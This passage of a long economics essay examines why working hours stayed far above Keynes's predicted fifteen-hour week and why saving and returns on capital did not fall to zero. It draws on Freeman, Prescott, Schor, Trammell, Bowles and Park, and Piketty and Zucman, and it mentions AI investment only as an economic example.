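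Suppose a clerk who works five extra hours a week for 46 weeks raises her chance of promotion by ten percentage points. If the better job pays £5,000 a year more, those 230 hours are worth an average of £500 for each year she might hold it, or about £2 an hour. If it pays £30,000 more, they are worth £3,000, or about £13 an hour.

Freeman reports that people work longer in occupations with more unequal pay, and that countries with more unequal pay have longer hours. But ambitious people who would have worked hard anywhere may seek out jobs with big prizes, which could explain the pattern across occupations. His theory fits France and Germany, where hours fell further and pay is much more equal. It is a poor fit for the decades before 1930, when incomes were very unequal but hours fell quickly.

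A clerk competing for promotion may choose to stay late, but her choice depends on what her colleagues do. If they all work five extra hours, each has the same chance of promotion as before, and anyone who goes home on time falls behind. They might all prefer a shorter week but be unable to get one unless they could agree on it.

Freeman also thinks Keynes underrated work itself. Colleagues provide company, and surveys find that 40 to 60 percent of American workers have dated someone from the office. Losing a job also makes people unhappier than the lost income alone can explain. Friedman adds that most jobs have become less unpleasant. Farmers and farm labourers have fallen from nearly half of the American workforce in 1870 to about 1 percent now, while professionals and managers have risen from less than 5 percent to more than a third.

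Some people certainly enjoy their work and freely choose to stay late. But the misery of unemployment is poor evidence that people want to work forty hours a week, because a fifteen-hour job would also provide colleagues and a sense of purpose. Friedman points out that Americans were moving from farms to offices long before their workweek stopped shrinking in the 1970s. The French and Germans moved into offices too, and their hours kept falling.

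### Paying for a long retirement

British men had to save for the long retirements that Crafts measured. A man of 65 could expect to live another 11.4 years in 1931 and 18.3 in 2011. Other things equal, a man retiring at 65 in 2011 needed 1.6 times the assets to maintain the same standard of living for the rest of his life.

Some pension schemes also penalised shorter hours. In one of Crafts's examples, a man whose pension is two-thirds of his final salary considers working half-time from the age of 55 to 65. If he earns £30,000 a year, he gives up £150,000 in pay over the ten years. His pension also drops from £20,000 a year to £10,000, which costs him another £114,000 at the male life expectancy of 1931, or £183,000 at that of 2011. At the 2011 life expectancy, he loses £333,000 in all, more than twice the pay he gives up.

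This is a good reason to keep working full-time in one's fifties, but retirement explains only a small part of the gap between Keynes's fifteen hours and the actual week. Suppose savings earn no interest and a man wants to live equally well every year from the age of 20. He could spend 90 percent of his pay while working if he had the career and retirement that men could expect in 1931, but only 72 percent with those of 2011. To spend as much as before, he would have to earn 24 percent more, which would lengthen a fifteen-hour week to about 19 hours, or less if his savings earned interest. British men averaged 35 hours in 2011.

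Long retirements do not explain why some countries have much shorter working weeks than others, since people in France and Germany also live long and stop work well before they die. How a country pays for pensions may matter more. A worker who relies on his own savings can have a better retirement by working an extra hour. If the government pays everyone the same pension out of taxes on wages, the extra hour does not raise his pension, and the tax gives him a reason not to work it.

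Saving for retirement is mostly a choice to take free time later in life. But Crafts also cites a 1994 survey in which 53 percent of men said their retirement age had an upper limit. Some of them might have preferred longer careers with shorter weeks, which their employers did not offer.

### Taxes or working-time rules

In 2004, the American economist Edward Prescott argued that taxes explain why Americans work more than Europeans. A tax on wages means workers give up less pay when they take an hour off, but it also makes them poorer, so it could reduce or increase the hours they work. Prescott's argument depends on governments returning the money as benefits and services that people would otherwise have bought. People are then on average about as well off as before, and only the substitution effect remains. Suppose an electrician in Germany keeps 12 euros of the last 30 he earns, while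 one in the United States keeps 18 dollars of 30. The German has less to gain from another hour's work, even if public services fully make up for the tax he pays.

The timing of tax changes supports Prescott. German adults worked about 28 hours a week in the 1950s and about 17 by the late 2010s, and Bick and colleagues cite research that attributes Europe's decline almost entirely to rising taxes. Boppart and Krusell note that American hours seemed to be falling until President Reagan cut taxes in the 1980s. But they add that, under their own theory, taxes would have to keep falling to stop American hours from declining as pay rises.

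Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote objected in 2005 that taxes could explain the difference only if people responded to them much more strongly than studies of individual workers suggest. They attributed most of the difference to unions and regulation. When jobs became scarce in Europe, unions campaigned for shorter hours, hoping to share the work among more people. Alesina and his colleagues thought long holidays then became more attractive to everyone, because time off is worth more when friends and relatives have it too.

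The evidence in *Global Working Hours* favours regulation as an explanation. Gethin and Saez found that people aged 20 to 59 work less where taxes on labour are higher, and that their hours fall when a country raises those taxes. Accounting for government transfers only partly weakens this link, so they conclude that income and substitution effects cannot be the whole explanation. The link disappears when they also account for working-time rules and the share of jobs in the formal economy.

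Taxes may still affect working hours. Countries with high taxes also tend to have strict regulation and few unrecorded jobs, so it is hard to separate the three statistically. Taxes may also push people into unrecorded work, in which case controlling for the size of the formal economy removes part of the effect of taxes. Bick and colleagues still think taxes and benefits may be the main reason that hours differ among rich countries. The safest conclusion is that regulation accounts for a good part of the difference and that the share due to taxes is uncertain.

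Both explanations fit western Europe after 1950, when taxes rose, rules tightened and hours fell. Regulation also fits the decades before the First World War, when unions and factory laws were already limiting hours but most workers paid little tax on their wages. Neither fits very well with the slow decline in the average American workweek after 1970.

A tax leaves people free to work as long as they like for less money, while a legal limit on hours does not. But a limit can also give people shorter hours that they want and cannot get on their own. If every clerk has to leave at five, none of them hurts their chances of promotion by doing so.

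Such limits protect workers only from competitors who are subject to them. In 2006, the German union IG Metall agreed to lengthen Volkswagen's 29-hour week to 33 hours or more without a pay increase, in return for the company's commitment to invest in its German plants. According to Freeman, Volkswagen would otherwise have moved production to countries with lower wages.

### Employers who prefer long hours

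The American economist Juliet Schor argued in *The Overworked American* (1992) that employers want the long week more than workers do. Some costs, such as training and health insurance, depend on how many people a firm employs and hardly at all on how long they work. A firm that needs 1,200 hours of work a week can employ 40 people for 30 hours each or 30 people for 40. If each person costs £5,000 a year in training and insurance, the longer week saves the firm £50,000 a year. Schor thought that workers therefore received their share of rising productivity as pay, spent it, and got used to spending it.

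Spencer (2023), in *Marx, Keynes and the future of working time*, traces the conflict over hours back to Karl Marx, who expected employers to make the working day as long as they could and thought workers would shorten it mainly by organising. Keynes, in Spencer's reading, assumed that employers would pass on the gains from higher productivity partly as shorter hours. Spencer argues that full employment was necessary for Keynes's goal because it would strengthen workers' bargaining position.

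Unpaid overtime is some evidence of pressure from employers. Freeman reports that 10.2 million Americans did unpaid work at home in 2004 on top of their paid work, for an average of 6.8 hours a week. They may have hoped for promotion or feared losing their jobs.

If many people wanted a 30-hour week, however, a firm could offer one, deduct the extra cost of training and insurance from wages, and choose from many applicants. Few firms do this, which suggests that the demand is smaller than Schor believed. Freeman also reports that Americans are more likely than Europeans to say they would rather work more hours than fewer at their present wage. These answers partly reflect mortgages and other bills that people took on while working full-time, so they do not show what those people would have chosen at the start. Still, they make it hard to believe that employers are forcing most Americans to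 work longer than they want to.

Employers in France and Germany have the same reasons to prefer long hours, but hours there fell. Employers' preference can explain why unions and laws were needed to shorten hours, and perhaps why hours stayed long where these were weak. It cannot explain the differences between countries unless workers had more power in some than in others. This explanation is the clearest case of constraint, because it assumes that workers would accept lower pay for a shorter week but are not offered one.

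### Gains that bypassed the typical worker

Friedman argues that most Americans never received the pay rises that should have shortened their week. Adjusted for inflation, the average hourly wage of nonsupervisory workers rose from $12.27 in 1947 to $21.23 in 1973, but by 2013 it had fallen to $20.13. The workweek stopped shrinking at about the same time. Friedman puts it at just under 39 hours in 1970 and 39.2 in 2007.

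These figures are consistent with Boppart and Krusell's formula. With a ν of 0.23, the rise in wages before 1973 should have reduced hours by about 12 percent, and the small fall afterwards should have raised them by about 1 percent. On this account, Americans were free to choose their hours and wanted more leisure all along, but could not afford it once their wages stopped growing.

The people who did receive large gains did not take them as leisure, which counts against this account. Freeman reports that well-paid Americans used to work fewer hours than poorly paid ones and now work more. Friedman could reply that high earners also had the most to gain from an extra hour. In that case, fairer pay would shorten the typical worker's week only if it did not bring the same incentive to work longer hours.

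Friedman's explanation also fits poorly with the evidence from other countries. He says that inequality widened in practically all the rich countries, yet hours continued to fall in most of them. His explanation would still work if typical pay kept growing faster in those countries than in the United States, but his figures cover only the United States. Even in the United States, the workweek stopped shrinking only in some data series, and the one that Boppart and Krusell use shows a slow decline after 1970.

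Friedman acknowledges that unequal gains are only part of the explanation, because median family income still rose by 0.6 percent a year between 1973 and 2007. He also points to habit, people's concern with their social position, and goods such as telephones that become necessities once everyone else has them.

If ordinary wages had kept rising by 2.1 percent a year after 1973, as they had since 1947, they would have been about 2.3 times their 1973 level by 2013. With a ν of 0.23, the average week would then have been about 32 hours, compared with the 38.5 that Friedman reports for 2012. Americans could therefore have lost six or seven hours of leisure a week to unequal gains, but even with a much fairer distribution, they would still have worked more than twice as long as Keynes suggested.

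## New goods, social rank and the growth of wants

Keynes expected that within about a century people would meet their absolute needs, the ones they feel regardless of what others have. He was roughly right about food and shelter. In a chapter of the book edited by Pecchi and Piga, the economist Joseph Stiglitz divides world output in the mid-2000s, more than $48 trillion, among six and a half billion people and gets about $7,000 each, enough to lift everyone out of poverty. Output per person in the rich countries was several times higher, yet most workers there still had full-time jobs. They were working for some things that had not existed in 1930 and for others that they wanted because other people had them.

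### Enough of what already exists

In his talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Philip Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is the horse. Each additional horse is worth less than the one before, so an economist there might conclude that more consumption would add little to well-being. Trammell suspects that a middle-class American is still better off than a middle-class member of the horse society could be with any number of horses. He compares the middle class in both societies to exclude the pleasure of owning more horses than anyone else.

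In a simple version of his model, someone who consumes an amount c of a good gets 1 − 1/c units of enjoyment from it. As c grows, enjoyment approaches 1 but never reaches it. All goods cost the same, so people divide their spending equally among them.

| Total spending | Enjoyment with 1 good | With 2 goods | With 4 goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 2.40 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1.80 | 3.20 |
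| 40 | 0.975 | 1.90 | 3.60 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A woman who doubles her spending from 20 to 40 gains 0.025 units if there is one good to buy and 0.4 units, sixteen times as much, if there are four. If the number of goods grows as fast as her spending, each extra pound is worth as much to her as the last.

New goods can therefore make a large difference to working hours. If every hour of work is equally unpleasant, pay rises eightfold and nobody invents anything new to buy, a worker in this model cuts her week from 48 hours to 17, close to what Keynes suggested. If the number of goods also rises 1.8-fold, she works 30 hours, and if it rises 2.8-fold, she still works 48. The figures depend on how quickly enjoyment of each good levels off. But Keynes's forecast of the working week could have been badly wrong even if he was right about the goods of 1930.

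Trammell does not think that every new product has this effect. A loaf twice the usual size gives people nothing they could not have had from two ordinary loaves. An antibiotic gives them something new, because in 1930 even a millionaire with an infected wound could not have bought one. Many growth models assume that enough of the old goods can make up for the lack of new ones. In the abstract of a later paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell argues that the usual models exaggerate how far growth will lead people to turn from consumption to other things, which would include leisure.

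In Trammell's model, people always want a little more of every good. Saint-Paul (2017), in *Secular Satiation*, assumes that they become satiated with each good, and asks whether they would then stop wanting more. Suppose people want ten of every good, consuming c of a good gives them c − c²/20 units of enjoyment, and a country makes ten each of ten goods. If it makes a little over nine of each instead, it can use the resources it saves to make the same amount of an eleventh. People lose about 0.4 units of enjoyment from the old goods and gain almost 5 from the new one. Unless invention is very expensive, a sensible planner would never leave people satiated.

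Saint-Paul argues that market prices reflect what goods cost to make, so inventors cannot tell from them that people have lost interest in having more of those goods. He finds that the same economy could become a "leisure society", where people have enough of each good and hours shrink towards zero, or a "consumer society", where new goods keep arriving and hours stay the same. The outcome depends partly on expectations. People who expect more new goods save more to buy them, which lowers interest rates and makes invention cheaper. Saint-Paul suggests that Europe and America may have taken different paths in this way. That seems doubtful, since firms sell most new goods in both places.

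### What people buy as they get richer

Ernst Engel, a German statistician, observed in 1857 that richer families spend a smaller share of their budgets on food. Economists call this Engel's law. The share also falls as countries grow richer, which helps explain why so few Americans still work on farms.

People may spend a smaller share of their budgets on food because they have eaten enough, but also because there are more other things to buy. Greenwood and Uysal (2004), in *New Goods and the Transition to a New Economy*, find that new goods reduce the need to explain the decline of farming by satiation. They also estimate that American economic welfare grew by at least 1.5 percent a year between 1800 and 2000, and perhaps by as much as 10 percent, depending on the measure. The lower rate compounds to a twentyfold gain and the higher one to a gain of almost 200 million times, so economists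 have no settled way to value new goods.

Comparing rich and poor households in the same year is a better test of satiation, because they can all buy the same things. Saint-Paul cites a study by Alessio Moneta and Andreas Chai, who found that spending on many kinds of goods stops rising above some level of income. In 1968, spending on leisure goods and household goods flattened out among richer households, and spending on leisure services peaked. The peak in leisure services later disappeared, and Saint-Paul thinks this is because the category had come to include new services. This fits the idea that people can have enough of existing goods and still want new ones, but it is not conclusive, because price changes can also make a peak disappear. Spending on energy also peaked in 1968, but that peak had gone by 1978, after the oil shock.

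Much of the extra spending has gone on services. Leonardo Becchetti, another contributor to Pecchi and Piga's book, notes that manufacturing had shrunk to about 20 percent of output or less, and thinks Keynes would have been almost correct if he had predicted only the hours people spend making material goods. Stiglitz lists health, education and culture among the things people spend more on. Becker and Rayo expect the demand for medical treatment to grow without limit, because people always want longer and healthier lives.

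Higher spending on services is weaker evidence of growing wants than it looks. A teacher's time becomes more expensive as wages rise elsewhere, so parents may pay more for the same lesson. Stiglitz adds that some spending replaces things people used to get for free. Mothers who took jobs had less time to help at their children's schools, the schools got worse, and parents then needed more income to pay for private education.

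### Entertainment that takes time

Some new goods encourage people to work less. A streaming subscription, for example, fills many evenings for little money. Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2020), in *Cheap Thrills*, calculate that a month of streaming costs about as much, after inflation, as one ticket to a silent film did in 1919. Overall, American recreation prices have fallen relative to other prices by about 0.75 percent a year since 1900, or by more than half in total.

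Using data from 42 countries, Kopytov and colleagues estimate that when recreation prices fall one percentage point a year faster, hours worked per person fall about a quarter of a point a year faster. They conclude that cheaper recreation has reduced hours about a third as much as the income effect has, or about a quarter of the two effects combined. They report that John Owen also arrived at a quarter in 1971, for American hours between 1900 and 1961, while Guillaume Vandenbroucke put the share at only 7 percent for 1900 to 1950.

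If the figure of a quarter is right, the income effect is weaker than the long decline in hours suggests. The ν in Boppart and Krusell's formula would fall from 0.23 to about 0.17. An eightfold rise in pay would then, by itself, shorten a 48-hour week to 34 hours instead of 30.

Cheap entertainment may also help explain why well-paid Americans now work longer than poorly paid ones. Kopytov and colleagues found that people with little education spend more of their recreation budget on audio and video, which have become much cheaper. Graduates spend more on admissions, lessons and club memberships, which have become more expensive.

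In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2020) found that American men aged 21 to 30 spent 60 percent more time on recreational computer use, including games, in 2014–17 than in 2004–07, an increase of 2.7 hours a week. Young men also worked less over this period, so they might have played more simply because they had more time. To test this, Aguiar and colleagues estimated how people divide up extra free time when, for example, a recession hits their state and industry harder than others. Extra free time would explain a rise of only 22 percent. Aguiar and colleagues attribute the rest to better computers and games, and estimate that the improvement reduced young men's paid work by about 2 percent, nearly half of its total decline. They found no such effect on older men and a much smaller one on women.

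Two percent of a forty-hour week is less than an hour. Still, inventions do not always give people more reason to earn money, and if the best new goods were nearly free, they could lead people to take more leisure.

### Tastes that people acquire

Becker and Rayo argue that people judge what they have against what they used to have and what others around them have. They think humans evolved to do this, and compare it to the way the eye registers light relative to its surroundings. On their account, even absolute needs may have no limit, because people soon get used to whatever they buy and want more.

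Suppose a man's satisfaction depends on how far his spending exceeds 80 percent of what he spent the year before. On a steady £20,000 a year, the excess is £4,000. If he raises his spending to £30,000 and keeps it there, the excess is £14,000 in the first year but only £6,000 in the next. If he then goes back to £20,000, which used to content him, he falls £4,000 short. Once he is used to the higher income, he therefore finds it hard to trade income for free time.

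But the argument also applies to leisure. Someone who has had Fridays off for ten years might hate to lose them. Stiglitz proposes that people learn to enjoy both goods and leisure by having them. In one of his examples, two people start with the same tastes, but the one with the lower wage buys less and gets better at enjoying free time. When their wages later become equal, they still choose different working hours. A small initial difference between whole societies could grow in the same way. *New Demand Economics* (2025), a theoretical paper, similarly allows for several stable outcomes when education changes what households value.

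Stiglitz has France and the United States in mind:

| France as a percentage of the United States | 1970 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 73 | 105 |
| Hours worked per person | 99 | 67 |
| Output per person | 73 | 71 |

Compared with Americans, the French took their whole gain in productivity as free time. Learned tastes could explain why the gap became so wide and has lasted, but Stiglitz admits he cannot always say what starts such a divergence. Taxes or working-time rules could have started this one, and the French could then have learned to value their long holidays. His mathematics does not guarantee divergence. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption about tastes, learning has no effect on hours.

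### Galbraith and Hayek on created wants

Stiglitz thinks that firms have more reason to teach people to buy things than to teach them to enjoy music or art, much of which nobody owns. John Kenneth Galbraith had gone further half a century earlier in *Consumer Behavior and the Dependence Effect* (1958), an extract from his book *The Affluent Society*. He argued that nobody can justify production by the wants it satisfies if it also creates those wants. He compared people who praise such production to onlookers who applaud a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel that the squirrel is turning.

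Galbraith thought production created wants in two ways. People see what their neighbours have and want it too, and producers advertise, spending about $10 billion in the United States in 1956. He thought the success of advertising proved that the wants were not urgent, because a hungry man does not need anyone to tell him about food. In the 1998 edition of *The Affluent Society*, he concluded that without advertising and salesmanship, the last part of the economy's output would be worth nothing.

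Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961, in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, that hardly any wants are original in Galbraith's sense. People are perhaps born wanting food, shelter and sex, and learn to want everything else from others. Nobody wanted novels before they existed, but that does not make a taste for Jane Austen worthless. Hayek granted that producers influence what people want, but argued that none can decide what a customer will like, because each competes with all the others.

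Hayek was right that the origin of a want does not determine its importance. A diabetic may learn of a new drug from an advertisement and still need it badly. Hayek also found a gap in Keynes's two classes of needs. Most goods in a civilised country fit neither class, because people want them only after seeing that they exist, but do not want them in order to feel superior.

Galbraith may still have been partly right. A reviewer in Partisan Review (1958) took a sensible middle position, arguing that extra production in America was much less urgent than a century earlier, whether people's wants were spontaneous or created. Neither Galbraith nor Hayek measured how much advertising adds to total spending. It can't be inferred from the size of advertising budgets, since much advertising may only move customers from one brand to another.

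Keynes's essay does badly as a forecast on either view, because a forty-hour week is just as long whether or not advertisers persuaded people to want the things they work to buy. Galbraith's argument matters more for whether people would lose much by working and buying less.

### How much rank explains

Stiglitz shows that if people cared only about leisure and about consuming more than others, a general pay rise would not change their working hours. Whatever the wage, working 1 percent longer would still raise a person's consumption by 1 percent relative to his neighbours'. But hours have fallen a long way since 1870, so people must care about more than leisure and relative consumption.

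The American economist Thorstein Veblen argued in 1899 that people copy the spending of the rich. Bowles and Park (2005), in *Emulation, Inequality, and Work Hours*, used this idea to predict that inequality lengthens the working week. Suppose a woman would work 30 hours a week if she ignored the rich, but every £10 that a rich person spends makes her feel £1 poorer. If the rich earn twice her hourly pay and also work 30 hours, she works 36. If everyone's pay doubles, she still works 36, but if only the pay of the rich doubles, she works 42.

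Bowles and Park tested the prediction on ten rich countries between 1963 and 1998. They measured inequality by comparing earnings at the 90th percentile with those in the middle. They allowed for wages, national income, unemployment, union membership and women's share of jobs, as well as lasting differences between countries and changes common to all of them. An increase in inequality of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in their data, went with 3.4 percent longer working hours, or about 60 more hours a year for someone who works 1,800. With two other measures of inequality, the figures were 2.2 and 1.8 percent.

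Freeman's explanation, that unequal pay makes promotion more valuable, would also produce this pattern. Bowles and Park therefore tried a measure based only on differences in average pay between industries, because working late does not impress employers in other industries, who cannot see it. This measure also predicted longer hours. They also cite a study whose result is hard to explain by promotion. In it, David Neumark and Andrew Postlewaite found some evidence that American women were more likely to have a job if their sister's husband earned more than their own husband did.

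Rank probably affects working hours, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Bowles and Park's main estimate was three times as large when they did not allow for lasting differences between countries, so most of the simple correlation between inequality and hours comes from other differences between countries such as Sweden and the United States. They did not include changes in working-time rules, which could account for some of the remaining correlation.

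Even at face value, Bowles and Park's estimate explains little of Keynes's error. British men worked 1,840 hours in 2011, and a fifteen-hour week would have meant 780. By their estimate, if inequality fell by one standard deviation, working time would fall by 3.4 percent, or about 63 hours, which is 6 percent of the gap. Inequality explains more of the differences between countries. They calculate that it accounts for 59 percent of the difference in hours between Sweden and the United States in 1992.

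Rank could matter more than the 6 percent suggests, because people with equal incomes can also compete with each other, and a study of inequality would not measure that. But Bowles, writing with Oh and Park, explains the fall in hours over the twentieth century by both emulation and the political power of workers, who may want shorter hours than their employers choose even when they are trying to keep up with the rich.

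### Whether wants have a limit

People seem to reach a point where they want little more of a particular good, but nobody has shown that this is true of goods in general. The historical record could hardly show it, because people have kept inventing new things to buy for as long as anyone has measured working hours. Nor does the record show that wants are unlimited. In Trammell's model, less than a doubling in the number of goods during an eightfold pay rise would be enough to explain working weeks as long as today's.

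Time limits how much people can consume. Someone with 112 waking hours a week can only watch so many films and use so many rooms. She can still pay for better versions, or pay others to do her chores, and medicine that lengthens her life gives her more time to fill. But if she lacks the time to enjoy more of something she can afford, she has a reason to work less, and cheap entertainment has already led people to work slightly less.

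## Why saving and investment did not stop

Even if wants had a limit, people might keep adding to their wealth. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), published six years after his essay on leisure, Keynes gave a separate account of how accumulation might end. He thought capital could become so plentiful that people would earn almost nothing by owning it.

### How capital could stop earning a return

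Keynes argued that capital earns a return only because it is scarce. Suppose a laundry's washing machine costs £10,000, lasts ten years and brings in £1,500 a year after wages and running costs. The owner recovers the price and earns about 8 percent a year. Other people then buy machines and compete for customers, until each machine brings in only £1,000 a year. The laundry's machine still washes as many shirts as before, but the owner now only recovers its price.

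This process stops early if the rate of interest is high, because nobody will buy a machine that returns 2 percent when a loan pays 3. Keynes therefore wanted governments to keep interest rates low, and to step in if private investment was too small to employ everyone. He guessed that under those conditions, a country with modern technology and a population that was not growing rapidly could bring the return on capital down to about zero "within a single generation". In his last chapter, he gave the time as one or two generations.

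Ricardo had expected profits to fall because good land was scarce, whereas Keynes expected them to fall because capital could become plentiful. He welcomed this as "the euthanasia of the rentier", the person who lives on income from property. People could still save for old age, like the father of the poet Alexander Pope, who retired with a chest of guineas and paid his household expenses from it. But savings would no longer earn a return, so the tailor in Keynes's essay would gain nothing by waiting another year to be paid.

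Keynes thought investors could still earn money by taking risks and choosing uncertain investments well, although they might chase such gains so eagerly that as a group they lost money.

Keynes also saw that people might want to save even at a zero return. But nobody would invest at a loss, or lend at a negative interest rate while they could hold cash. Firms could not sell all they produced, so they would cut jobs until people were too poor to save, and net saving would end in poverty instead of leisure. The happier outcome required people to have all the savings they wanted by the time capital became abundant. Keynes thought it would be an "unlikely coincidence" if both happened at once. If people did become content with their savings, he expected it to happen earlier, while interest was still falling. His forecast therefore depends, like Mill's and Ramsey's, on whether people ever feel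 they own enough.

### Saving since 1980

Net saving has not fallen towards zero. Bauluz, Brassac and colleagues (2025), in *Global Wealth Accumulation and Ownership Patterns, 1800-2025*, combined national accounts from around the world to produce these estimates:

| World | 1980 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross saving, as a share of gross output | 20.9% | 25.4% |
| Wear and obsolescence, as a share of gross output | 13.0% | 14.9% |
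| Net saving, as a share of net output | 9.0% | 12.3% |
| Wealth, as a share of a year's net output | 391% | 627% |
| Income from capital, as a share of net output | 29% | 36% |
| Net return on capital, without price gains | 7.5% | 5.6% |

More than half of gross saving only replaces capital that has worn out or become obsolete. But the rest has grown faster than output, so the world was further from a stationary state in 2025 than in 1980.

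World wealth rose from 385 percent of national income in 1980 to 631 percent in 2025, but this increase overstates how much people accumulated. Of the 2025 figure, 118 points are wealth that already existed in 1980, 268 come from saving since then, and 245 come from rises in the relative price of assets. These price rises produced about half of the wealth added since 1980. Without them, the ratio would have been 386 percent, almost the same as in 1980, because people saved just enough for capital to keep up with income.

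In *Capital is Back*, Piketty and Zucman (2013) use a formula in which, leaving price changes aside, the ratio of wealth to income eventually equals the saving rate divided by the growth rate. A country that saves 10 percent of its income and grows by 2 percent a year ends up with wealth worth five years' income. At that point, saving adds 2 percent to wealth each year, so wealth grows as fast as income. If growth slows to 1 percent, the ratio eventually rises to ten. If growth stops, people can still save 10 percent of their income, and the ratio keeps rising.

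In the eight largest rich economies, private wealth rose from 2–3 times national income in 1970 to 4–6 times in 2010. Piketty and Zucman attribute this to slower growth and to a recovery in asset prices, which wars and government policies had held down. They also find that wealth in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe was 6–7 times national income, when many people lived comfortably on the return from it. Evidently, a country can own a lot of capital by today's standards and still earn a return on it.

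Figures for some rich countries fit Keynes's forecast better than the world average does. Gross saving in North America and Oceania has generally been below 20 percent of output, compared with 35 to 40 percent in East Asia. Friedman estimated that the United States in 2013 saved roughly 18 percent of its output and lost roughly 16 percent to wear and obsolescence, which left only about 2 percent to add to its wealth. But Americans still had uses for more capital, and they borrowed heavily from abroad to invest more than they saved.

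### Interest rates and the return on capital

Keynes's forecast was much more accurate about interest rates. The neutral rate is the interest rate, after inflation, that neither speeds up the economy nor slows it down. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑Pandemic Global R* (2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimates that the neutral rate for rich countries was about 3 percent in the early 1990s and below zero after the 2008 financial crisis. It rose after the pandemic, to about 0.5 percent in 2024. The 2024 estimate is rough, and the true figure could easily have been slightly negative or above 1 percent.

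The rise has not returned interest rates to their earlier levels. A post by the same bank, Liberty Street Economics (2025), called reports of the death of low neutral rates "greatly exaggerated". Kitco's *One neutral rate estimate suggests Fed's policy stance is accommodative, paper says* (2026) reports that the American central bank's rate stood at 3.5 to 3.75 percent in August 2026, perhaps half a point above neutral by its policymakers' long-run estimates. Subtracting the central bank's 2 percent inflation target gives a real neutral rate of about 1 percent. A newer estimate from the San Francisco Fed implies a higher one.

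The safe interest rate can be low even when capital is not abundant. Investors accept less interest on government bonds because they expect to get their money back and can sell the bonds quickly. The New York economists attribute about a third of the fall in the safe rate between 1990 and 2019 to growing demand for this safety and ease of sale. Ricardo Caballero, Emmanuel Farhi and Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas (2017), in *Rents, Technical Change, and Risk Premia*, found that productive capital in the United States earned a fairly constant return while safe rates fell.

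The return in the table fell from 7.5 to 5.6 percent, but it covers housing as well as business capital, and rising asset prices alone can reduce it. A flat that earns £10,000 a year in rent returns 5 percent if it is worth £200,000. If its price rises to £250,000 and the rent stays the same, the return falls to 4 percent, even though the amount of housing has not changed.

Keynes's defenders could reply that the pure return on capital did fall to about zero, and that everything above the safe rate is a reward for risk and skill. But Keynes expected capital to earn "little more" than its wear and obsolescence, plus some margin for risk, and a margin of four or five percentage points seems too large to fit that description. Bauluz and colleagues suspect that owners have also gained bargaining power over workers and that some companies face less competition, though they cannot say how much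 either contributed.

Rentiers did not disappear either, and income from capital has become more common, although Keynes expected it to dwindle. Milanovic and Ranaldi (2026) find that the share of the world's population with more than $100 a year in such income has risen from 12 to 27 percent this century. Few of these people could live on it, so most are not rentiers in Keynes's sense.

How quickly the return on capital falls depends partly on whether capital can replace labour. If every lorry needs a driver and all the drivers already have lorries, one more lorry is worthless. Keynes used this reasoning when he wrote that a given labour force can make good use of only so much capital. If lorries drive themselves, another one is useful as long as there is freight to carry. In the extreme case, which Piketty and Zucman call a "robot economy", capital produces output without any labour, and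 the return does not fall however much capital people accumulate. They think capital may already replace labour easily enough in rich countries for capital's share of income to rise as it accumulates. That share has risen, but changes in bargaining power could also have caused the rise.

### New uses for capital

Bibow's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* gives population growth as one reason accumulation continued. The world had about two billion people in 1930 and has about eight billion now. Between 1980 and 2025, world population grew by slightly less than 1.4 percent a year. If capital is worth about four years' income, a rough calculation suggests that giving the added people as much capital as everyone else took between 5 and 6 percent of income a year, or about half of average net saving. Population growth is now below 1 percent a year, and demographers expect it to fall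 to half a percent or less in the coming decades, so this outlet for saving is shrinking.

Bibow also points out that some regions are much closer than others to having enough capital. China showed how fast a poor country can build up its capital stock, and many countries have hardly begun. He dates a lasting decline in rich countries' accumulation to the 1970s and, citing Ramsey's rule, suggests that it may have come too early.

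Bibow also blames vested interests. Keynes ended his 1936 book by predicting that ideas would prove stronger than vested interests, and Bibow thinks Keynes underestimated the resistance. This helps explain why governments never took as much control of investment as Keynes wanted. It is less convincing as an explanation of why capital still earns a return, since capital does so even in countries with high taxes and strong unions.

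One of Bibow's examples shows a conflict between Keynes's two forecasts, because a society can't keep living at leisure on its capital if that capital earns nothing. American households own more than $1 million each on average, so if they all owned the same amount and earned 5 percent, each would receive about $50,000 a year without working. If capital earned nothing, a household that spent $50,000 a year would use up its million in twenty years. Wages would presumably be higher in Keynes's world, because owners would take a smaller share of output, but people would have to work to receive them.

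Keynes's main mistake was probably to underestimate how much new technology would add to the demand for capital. He expected methods and tastes to keep changing even after capital had become abundant, yet he felt sure that the demand for capital was "strictly limited". A country with all the machines it could use in 1936 would have had no equipment for making computers. New products need new factories, and better methods make existing equipment obsolete before it wears out, so savers still have something to invest in.

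AI is a current example of continued investment. The Next Web (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, reports that by late October 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to thirty years, along with some unrelated items. Alphabet and Meta have been investing so heavily that they are spending more cash than they bring in.

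Even this is small compared with the world's saving. If world output is about $115 trillion a year, gross saving at 25.4 percent is about $29 trillion. The five companies' commitments, to be paid over many years, equal roughly a tenth of one year's saving. The build-out matters more as evidence that a new technology can still attract very large investment almost a century after Keynes thought the demand for capital could soon run out.

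Nobody yet knows whether the investment in AI will pay off. If it fails, it may resemble the railway mania that Mill thought had kept English profits up by using up surplus savings. If AI systems can do most of the work that people do, the economy would move closer to the case of the self-driving lorries, where more capital need not lower the return. The New York economists name an expected rise in productivity from AI and the prospect of more government borrowing as two plausible reasons why the neutral rate has gone up since the pandemic.

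### Whether the rich stop

A worker who has enough can cut her hours, which lowers her income. The owner of a £1 billion fortune that earns 5 percent receives about £137,000 a day whether or not she works, and whatever she does not spend or give away makes her richer. If she loses interest in buying things, her fortune grows faster. Companies also save for her by keeping part of their profits. Keynes thought that institutions were already saving more than enough in the 1930s.

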